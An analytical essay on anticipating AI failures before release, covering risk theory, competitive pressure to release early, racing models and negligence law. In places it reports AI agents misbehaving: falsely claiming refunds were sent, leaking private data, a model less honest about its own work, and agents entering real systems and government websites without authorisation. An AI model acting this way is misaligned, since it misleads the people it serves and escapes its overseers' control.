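# Anticipating Risk Before Releasing AI: Competitive Pressure and the Limits of Foresight

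## What it would mean to anticipate everything

Before releasing an AI system, a firm has to judge how the system could cause harm and whether the chance of that harm is low enough to accept. Competitors, investors and customers push the firm to release early, but if something then goes wrong, courts, regulators and the public blame it for what it failed to foresee. People who blame the firm often assume that it could have foreseen every failure before release if it had looked hard enough. That assumption is hard to assess because "every failure" can mean at least three different things, and a firm can hope to foresee every failure in only some of these senses.

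The systems at issue are learning systems, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its makers wrote. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Many firms that will never train one build products on them.

### The refund agent

A hypothetical retailer puts an AI agent, a language model with access to its order and payment systems, in charge of customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order, decides whether the store's policy allows a refund and, if so, issues it. It handles 100,000 conversations a day. Firms already use support agents with real customers. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week randomised test in which an agent that revises its own prompts raised self-service cancellations by 4.8 percentage points.

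Anyone would quickly think of some ways the refund agent could fail. It could refund an order past the return window, refund the same order twice, or pay a customer who sent a doctored photograph of a broken vase.

Other failures take more thought to anticipate, or some experience of real systems. The payment system may answer a refund request with "processing", and the agent may tell the customer that the money has been sent, only for the refund to fail later. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, tests for this mistake. The agent may also check the wrong order. In one conversation in *CARE* (2026), which concerns a production customer-service agent, the customer named one merchant and the agent looked up an order from another, delivered three days earlier. The customer confirmed the wrong order card, and the conversation was transferred to a human before anyone had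 checked the right order. Or the agent may disclose private information. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent reminded itself in its planning notes to keep the customer's internal risk flags private, then disclosed them in its reply.

Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 current models in simulated companies on 41 tasks, six of which involved refunds and orders. In one, a customer had written on the support ticket that an employee had already agreed to a full refund, and the agent had to report on the ticket without confirming that claim. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, most often a false claim about an action or a record. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four best models overall, committed violations in 12 of its 18 refund and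 order runs, while GPT-6 Astra committed none. The researchers built a temptation into every task, so the 40% figure does not estimate how often an agent would fail on ordinary email. Still, capable models failed in ways a retailer could have listed in advance.

Surprising failures can occur without an attack. Some agents consult a memory of past conversations when a new one begins. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with happy customers, so it begins offering refunds to people who never asked for one. To test this mechanism, the researchers gave seven models 40 hand-built cases of past experience in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the firm. The researchers wrote those histories to encourage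 that choice, so the test doesn't show how often real histories would. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent records a success without the circumstances that justified it, then repeats the action by default. For example, a refund agent that once accepted a late return because the courier had lost the parcel might remember only that it accepts late returns.

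### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a property or condition that can cause harm if circumstances activate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international standard and gives high voltage as an example. The refund agent's most obvious hazard is its power to send money without a person's approval. A *contingency* is a situation that may arise in use and in which the system may cause harm, such as two customers called J. Martin ordering the same kettle on the same day. The *failure mode* is the way the system then goes wrong, such as by refunding the wrong J. Martin. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, for example after the retailer makes the payment system reject any refund whose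 order number does not match the sender's address.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguished hazard from risk using the example of an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. Better safeguards reduce the risk but never bring it to zero.

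They also gave risk a form exact enough to calculate with. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer yields a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose the refund agent overpays by $20 in one conversation out of a thousand. At 100,000 conversations a day, that is 100 mistakes costing $2,000. Suppose it also has a fault that, once in fifty million conversations, sets off a run of false refunds worth $1 million. That happens about once in 500 days, so it also averages $2,000 a day. The retailer can absorb the overpayments without noticing, but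 it needs a plan for the run of false refunds.

All of this assumes that someone can supply the probabilities. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses "risk" only for cases in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics. It uses "uncertainty" when no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique. The share of conversations in which the agent misreads a delivery date is a risk, since the retailer can sample ten thousand conversations and count the errors. The chance that a fraud ring will find a new way to talk the agent into refunds next spring is an uncertainty.

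Kaplan and Garrick did not accept this barrier. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, to be used precisely when data are scarce. Knight partly agreed, writing that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision. The distinction matters more when a firm has to defend its estimate to outsiders, who can check a measured error rate against the records but can do much less to check a belief about what will happen next spring.

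In both of Knight's cases, someone has thought of the event. An *unknown unknown* is a failure mode that nobody involved has thought of, so nobody has given it a probability. Knight allowed for these too, ending a list of uncertainties with occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that missing them hardly counts as an error of judgement. What is unknown depends on who is looking. Kaplan and Garrick recall a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside, but the people who put the snake there knew it was not. The agent that volunteers refunds may be an unknown unknown to a retailer but familiar to anyone who has read Shao and colleagues. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, describes the same limit in terms of time, because an analyst has only part of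 the eventually relevant knowledge available on the day.

### Three meanings of complete anticipation

**Listing every failure.** Taken literally, anticipating everything requires a complete list of failures. Suppose that thirty yes-or-no facts can change the right answer to a refund request: whether the item was a gift, whether the customer paid partly by voucher, and so on. These facts combine in more than a billion ways. At 100,000 conversations a day, the agent would need about 29 years to meet each combination once, even if no combination came up twice and every customer used the same words. Critics raised a similar objection to the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975. They argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick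 accepted the point about lists. The retailer could not finish its list because of the number of combinations alone, though the general case against complete anticipation also has other grounds.

**Covering every class of failure.** Reactor analysts don't list every crack in every pipe. They use categories such as "pipe break", which, as Kaplan and Garrick observed, covers breaks of many sizes and kinds. The retailer could likewise aim for a short list of classes and a safeguard for each. Sadon and colleagues offer six: false claims, unsupported promises, sensitive data sent to the wrong audience, actions against policy, obedience to planted text, and refusals of proper requests. Most of the failures above fit one of these classes, but the agent that volunteers refunds may not. If the policy leaves refunds to the agent's discretion, each one is honest, permitted and welcome to the customer,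 and the harm comes only from the total.

The retailer could fix the list by adding a class called "loses money". It could also add "anything else", which would make the list complete by definition but wouldn't help an engineer decide what to build. Broad classes make a list more complete but less useful. A tidy list that stops partway can still look finished, and Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness when no data support them.

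**Bounding the risk that remains.** The retailer might instead try to limit the total harm from all failures, including those it cannot name. Kaplan and Garrick took this approach in their reply to the reactor critics. They added a line to the table, scenario N + 1, for every scenario not already listed, and asked how probable it was. There is always some evidence, because nothing in this category has happened yet. Any failure that had happened would have its own line. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives how much a clean record should change the estimate.

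If the refund agent had an unlisted, serious failure that struck on average once in a million conversations, the probability of seeing none in a single day would be e^(−0.1), or about 90%, so one clean day is barely evidence of a lower rate. Over thirty days the probability falls to e^(−3), about 5%, so a clean month gives the retailer good reason to think the true rate is lower. This assumes that next month's conversations will resemble last month's, and that someone would have recognised the failure. Failures can be hard to recognise. *CARE* includes a second conversation with a frustrated customer, no stated refund status and an order card from the wrong merchant, and the final review classed it as expected behaviour.

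A bound can also come from limiting what the agent can do. If the payment system caps payouts on the agent's instructions at $1 million a day, false refunds cost at most that much a day, whether they result from a forged photograph, a skewed memory or something nobody has imagined. The cap has to be high enough to cover a normal day's honest refunds, so it is a loose bound on false ones. It also covers only money paid through that system, not other harms, such as a customer seeing her own fraud score. Aviation uses probabilistic bounds, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which isn't tied to any particular kind of failure.

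Whether the retailer could have anticipated everything therefore depends on which of these its critics mean. It cannot list every possible failure, but it can cover the classes of failure it has chosen, at a chosen level of detail. It can put a firm upper limit on stolen money, but only a much rougher estimate on leaked data. Kaplan and Garrick would add that a refund desk staffed by people also has unlisted failures, so the gap in the analysis does not by itself count against the machine. Courts ask what a careful firm should have expected, which is narrower than a full list.

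### Learned and written behaviour

A traditional refund program would contain a line such as "if more than 30 days have passed since delivery, refuse". A reviewer can read that line and know what it will do to every order that reaches it. Such programs have bugs, but the bugs are in the code, where a programmer can find them. Nobody writes an equivalent line in a language model. The retailer can state the 30-day rule in the agent's instructions, but how the agent handles a particular message still depends on patterns from its training, spread over billions of numbers that no reviewer can read as rules.

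A language-model agent can give different answers to the same request. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because both are predictable. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Regulators require flight-critical software to behave identically on every run, but language-model agents vary by nature. They can also have trouble when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

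Behaviour can also change after testing, even if the model itself does not. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. The share of harmful instructions it refused in a safety test fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A retailer that tests a refund agent in March may likewise find that, as the agent's memory grows, it behaves differently when answering email in June.

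### Use inside the firm

Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether or not the public uses it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and draws on the International AI Safety Report, which lists internal use as one form of deployment. If the retailer's own staff issue refunds through the agent for two months before any customer writes to it, the agent is moving real money from the first day.

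Firms can use frontier models internally for a long time before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 in use for six months before the public did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal deployment "upstream" of external release because firms use their most capable models to speed up their own research, which shapes the systems they later sell. Harm can reach outsiders even earlier, while a firm is still testing a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models, including an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-deployment security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

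## Why AI firms release early

A firm can use a new model internally for months, but it earns nothing from customers on that model until it releases it. Meanwhile, rivals keep releasing their own models, which makes the unreleased one less competitive. The pressure to release early depends on how quickly models become less competitive and on what the firm expects its rivals to do if it delays.

### What a six-week delay costs

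A trained model answers a question as well two years after release as on the first day, so customers who leave usually do so for something better. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly customers leave, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers can switch models by changing one string in their code.

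Zhang and colleagues used archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings to reconstruct the weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. They multiplied the volume of text each version handled by its posted price to calculate its share of all paid revenue. They counted a version as frontier if its capability at launch ranked in the top tenth of the versions then on sale. Because buyers need a few weeks to adopt a new version, they measured its decline from the fourth week.

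The median frontier version lost half its revenue share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4% of that share left. The speed of decline varied by type of use. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share of use halved in nine weeks. In role-play it took 29 weeks, and in translation there was no measurable decline.

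Rivals released comparable models so often that the data contain almost no months without such a release, which made it hard to establish who took the lost share. Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions more than 26 weeks old, at unchanged prices, kept a constant appeal to buyers, so any share these versions lost in a week measured how much the alternatives had improved. By this estimate, rivals' newer versions took 84% of the average first-year loss and the firm's own newer versions took 14%. The split depends on the assumptions. The rivals' part drops to 53% if only versions at least a year old are used as the baseline, and the firm's own newer versions take about a third if buyers tend to stay with one developer.

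Suppose a firm has a frontier version ready and holds it back for six weeks without improving it. On any later date the model faces the same rivals it would have faced anyway, so it earns the share it would have had by then. The firm loses the first six weeks, when the share is highest. With a half-life of twelve weeks, the lost fraction of the version's lifetime share is

1 − 2^(−6/12) ≈ 0.29

or 29%. For a model that customers use mainly for programming it would be 37%, and for one they use mainly for role-play, 13%.

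The loss is smaller in money, because the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year was earning nearly as many dollars as at the start. The big AI firms' total revenue grew more slowly, roughly tripling in a year at OpenAI and rising four and a half times at Anthropic. At those growth rates, losing six weeks would cost a version 16% to 20% of its lifetime revenue. The firm can also keep selling its previous model to some of the customers who would have used the new one.

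The 29% figure also holds only if the firm does nothing useful during the delay. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation advantage in measured capability multiplies a version's share by about fifteen, so a version with a small share would need to improve by about 0.13 standard deviations to regain what it lost by waiting. The frontier advances by about 0.12 standard deviations in six weeks. A firm that used the delay to improve its model's capability at that pace would recover nearly all of the lost share. A firm that used it for safety tests would recover share only to the extent that buyers noticed and valued the testing.

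OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to leave. The data doesn't include the AI firms' own consumer products or large companies with negotiated contracts. The retailer with the refund agent would probably move more slowly than an OpenRouter customer, since it would have to retest its refund rules on the new model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that such switching costs, along with selling AI inside larger software packages, protect big established firms. A smaller firm that sells only a model has less protection, so the 29% may be more accurate for it.

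### Why a firm that prefers caution still races

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," Hassabis said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that would all rather slow down don't.

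A small example explains most of why AI firms release early. Two firms have equally good models ready, in a market worth 10. Each can release now or test for six more weeks. If they release at the same time, each earns 5. If one goes first, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Each release without the extra tests carries a 10% chance of an accident that ruins both firms, perhaps because customers and governments turn against AI products. The table gives the expected earnings, with firm A's first.

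| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 5, 5 | 1.8, 7.2 |
| **A releases now** | 7.2, 1.8 | 4.05, 4.05 |

A earns more by releasing, whether B tests (7.2 against 5) or releases (4.05 against 1.8). B can reason the same way, so both release and each expects 4.05, although each would have had 5 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the chance of an accident rises to 40%, going first is worth only 4.8, less than the 5 a firm gets when both test, so a firm that trusts its rival to test will test too. But a firm that expects its rival to release still does better by releasing, which is worth 1.8, than by testing, which is worth 1.2. Both outcomes are now stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, releasing is always better when the chance of an accident is below 37.5%, and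 testing is always better when it is above 60%. The table includes only what the two firms stand to lose, so an accident that harmed other people but left both firms in business wouldn't change its numbers.

The use of this argument for AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who choose how much safety to give up for speed. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model leaves out how firms observe and respond to each other's moves, because each developer chooses only once.

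In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

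The headline's "prisoner's dilemma" may be the wrong game, though. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a firm wants to go ahead even if it is certain that its rivals will wait, but Hassabis and Amodei said at the forum that they would stop if everyone else did. If they meant it, their situation is like the 40% example, and reliable information about rivals might be enough to slow them down. If they perceive a risk closer to 10%, each firm would break a pause as soon as it benefited from doing so, and only enforcement would help. The remarks are weak evidence either way, because an executive loses nothing by making them.

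### How much faster competing labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model follows three labs through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Devoting more gets the lab to the end of the period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety research to catch up, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three labs' prospects.

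Under a common rule that slows all three labs together, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving its money a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 again make up for the later money, and 0.5 arise because the lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, while its two rivals bear the rest. The other 7.5 arise because waiting a month gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

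Gan then removes the contest and the shared hazard in turn.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap to the common rule. But if the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every advantage of speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

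The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, and how far a common rule would then slow them, but not whether they actually do race this hard.

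The results depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe. At 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and below about 12%, labs don't race as hard as Gan assumed, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher, but many researchers may still put the chance below the range in which the model works as intended.

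If one lab alone cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one a rule for everyone would bring. A voluntary agreement that sets no limit on speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, doesn't slow the labs in this model.

### When firms can hold back without enforcement

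In Gan's model, each lab chooses one level of effort and keeps to it. Real firms can respond to each other, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether that is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms at a safe pace. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it rises or stays the same as the gap widens. Each firm can see what the other is doing and can speed up, slow down or stop at any time.

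The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, and the possibilities match those in the two-firm table. When the danger is low, the firms race and can't sustain a joint slowdown. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

The boundaries between these cases depend on α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability; β, the rate at which its rival's progress reduces that profit; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Pacing becomes possible when the hazard of racing reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that stay within the limits of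 safety research then give up less growth, so a smaller hazard is enough to keep them there.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest model from its rival for a fixed time before deploying it. At the middle level of danger, provided the hazard can't grow too large, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build up a lead before its rival notices. Such a delay is realistic, since OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

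More openness doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and finds that faster detection can at first make cooperation less stable. A firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. If both wait, neither stops. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival won't stop under any circumstances, both keep going until disaster strikes.

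### An experiment with a simulated race

These models assume that people follow their incentives consistently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave by recruiting 338 participants online, pairing them and asking each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.

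The company in front at the end won 100 points. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For those who had chosen Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. But players chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, and those who were cautious in the gambling task were not noticeably more cautious as developers.

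Fernández Domingos and Han also found that a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had 80% to 90% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect only just reached statistical significance, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices.

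The researchers found both patterns after their registered predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm the patterns. Every player also had a rival, and no group played alone for comparison, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. The payments alone could have caused those choices, since two players who both chose Unsafe earned 2 points each in a round, while two who both chose Safe earned 1 each. The experiment does suggest that people match a rival's risky move, and that behaviour makes the bad outcome in the 40% example hard to escape.

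### Testing time and investors

If competition pushes firms to release early, one likely effect is less time for testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving safety testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

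Outside testers made similar complaints more than a year later, in July 2026. Some said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had days to test models where they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, attributed these problems to firms giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side".

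A shorter testing schedule doesn't by itself prove that a firm checks less, because automated tests can do in a day what took people weeks. Much of the evidence about shorter schedules also comes from testers, who have an interest in getting more time. But automation doesn't explain why a firm would limit outside testers' use of a model during the few days they have it, because automated tests use a model heavily and usage limits make them harder to run.

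Investors also put pressure on AI firms to release quickly. In September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that both needed steadily better models to justify those valuations. It also cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, which the industry will have to earn back.

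Zhang and colleagues show that a single model has little time to recover its training cost. At a profit margin of 60%, a model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train would need to be earning at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch. In practice, firms reuse much of the work in later models, so no single version has to recover the whole sum. But firms can spread the cost this way only if they keep releasing models.

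Share prices can also react to a rival's release within days. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in two Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Taboga, who reports these figures, warns against attributing the falls to the release alone, because semiconductor stocks were falling and the war between the United States and Iran was flaring up again at the same time. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build models but earn most of their money from other businesses, lost about 1% each. Even if only part of the fall was due to Kimi K3, an executive at a firm like Zhipu would have good reason to fear releasing after a rival.

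### Rewards for safety and benefits of speed

Courts and customers can also make a hasty release expensive. Mills notes that some people, including President Trump, expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to make firms build safe products. A retailer will drop an AI refund agent that falsely tells customers their money is on its way, and the firm that supplied the model will lose the account even if no regulator steps in.

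In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared releasing a flawed AI agent to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works best for failures that hurt the buyer. Bad brakes cause accidents that hurt the driver, and carmakers know that drivers will hear about them. It works less well when a model helps a customer harm somebody else, or when the damage is spread so widely that no single buyer has much reason to pay to prevent it. In those cases customers may even prefer the less careful product. Liability could give firms a reason to prevent such harms, but only those that a court can trace to the firm and that the firm has enough money to pay for.

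A different objection is that fast releases are good for the public. Zhang and colleagues compared two effects that a firm ignores when it improves a model. The firm takes profit from its rivals, which tempts it to invest more than is good for society, but it also gives buyers a better model than they pay for, which leads it to invest too little. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is about three quarters of the gain that buyers don't pay for. On balance, AI firms invest too little in better models, and a planner who counted everyone's gains would value a small improvement 17% more than the firm does.

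Zhang and colleagues' calculation leaves out accidents. Gan's includes them but leaves out what customers gain from better models, so the two results don't contradict each other, and neither settles how fast firms should go. Together, they suggest that the right speed depends on the product. Delaying a better translation tool deprives its users of a benefit and protects almost nobody. For a model that could help to attack a power grid, the harm from accidents might be larger than all the other terms in Zhang and colleagues' calculation.

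### Delays that firms accepted

A firm can hold back a finished model despite the pressure to release it, as OpenAI did on 28 September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in October, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

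*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

Beaumont gives no figure for the cost of the cancellation, which depends on how long OpenAI needed to produce a replacement. A frontier version loses about a fifth of its revenue share every four weeks at the half-life Zhang and colleagues measured, so OpenAI was giving up a real advantage. But both faults would have bothered paying customers, who don't want an agent that misreports its own work. The decision is therefore good evidence that a firm will drop a model its customers would find unreliable, but weaker evidence that it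 would drop one that endangered only people who aren't its customers.

Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage, before training. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The firm delayed mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

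If the next model also comes out six weeks late and the delay doesn't improve it, the earlier calculation applies and Anthropic loses about 29% of that version's lifetime share. The actual loss is probably smaller. A firm's research and chip supply can keep growing while one training run is delayed, so the firm may make up part of the lost time. In Gan's model, halving the computing power spent on capability lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

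For the same reason, the delay may not have added much safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the announcement a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's agreement. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

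Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

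## What the law expects firms to foresee

Many American states expect drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. A driver who hits a cow in thick fog can be blamed even if she couldn't have known the cow was there, because she should have expected that something might be on the road. Most of the law that applies to AI firms rests on the same idea. Courts usually ask whether a firm should have expected the general kind of harm that occurred, and whether it took the precautions a careful firm would have taken. They seldom ask whether it predicted the particular failure.

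### Foreseeability in negligence

To win a negligence case in an American court, an injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, broke it and thereby caused her harm. A risk counts against the defendant only if it was *reasonably foreseeable*, meaning that a careful person in the same position would have expected it.

A firm can be liable for an accident even if no one could have predicted how it would happen. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a young man in Mississippi was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed him. The state's supreme court held his employer liable. Anyone could have predicted that gasoline near an open flame might explode. The employer had to anticipate that class of accident, but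 not every way it could happen.

Much then depends on how broadly the court describes the class, and no rule sets the right breadth in advance. If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking a medicine, the user's lawyer will call the risk "bad medical advice", which any developer would expect. The developer's lawyer will say that nobody would expect the chatbot to give this particular advice to this patient after three hundred messages about something else.

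American courts apply a related test to products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff therefore has to point to a better design. If a refund agent disclosed a customer's private risk flags, the better design could be a version with no access to the flags. Under the official comments, sellers need not guard against every conceivable use or abuse, but they are treated as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so a firm can't make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it.

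California is easier on plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. An order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists several other private suits against OpenAI for joint handling. Such cases also raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product, since product law developed around physical goods. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies over its chatbot app.

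### How much care a risk justifies

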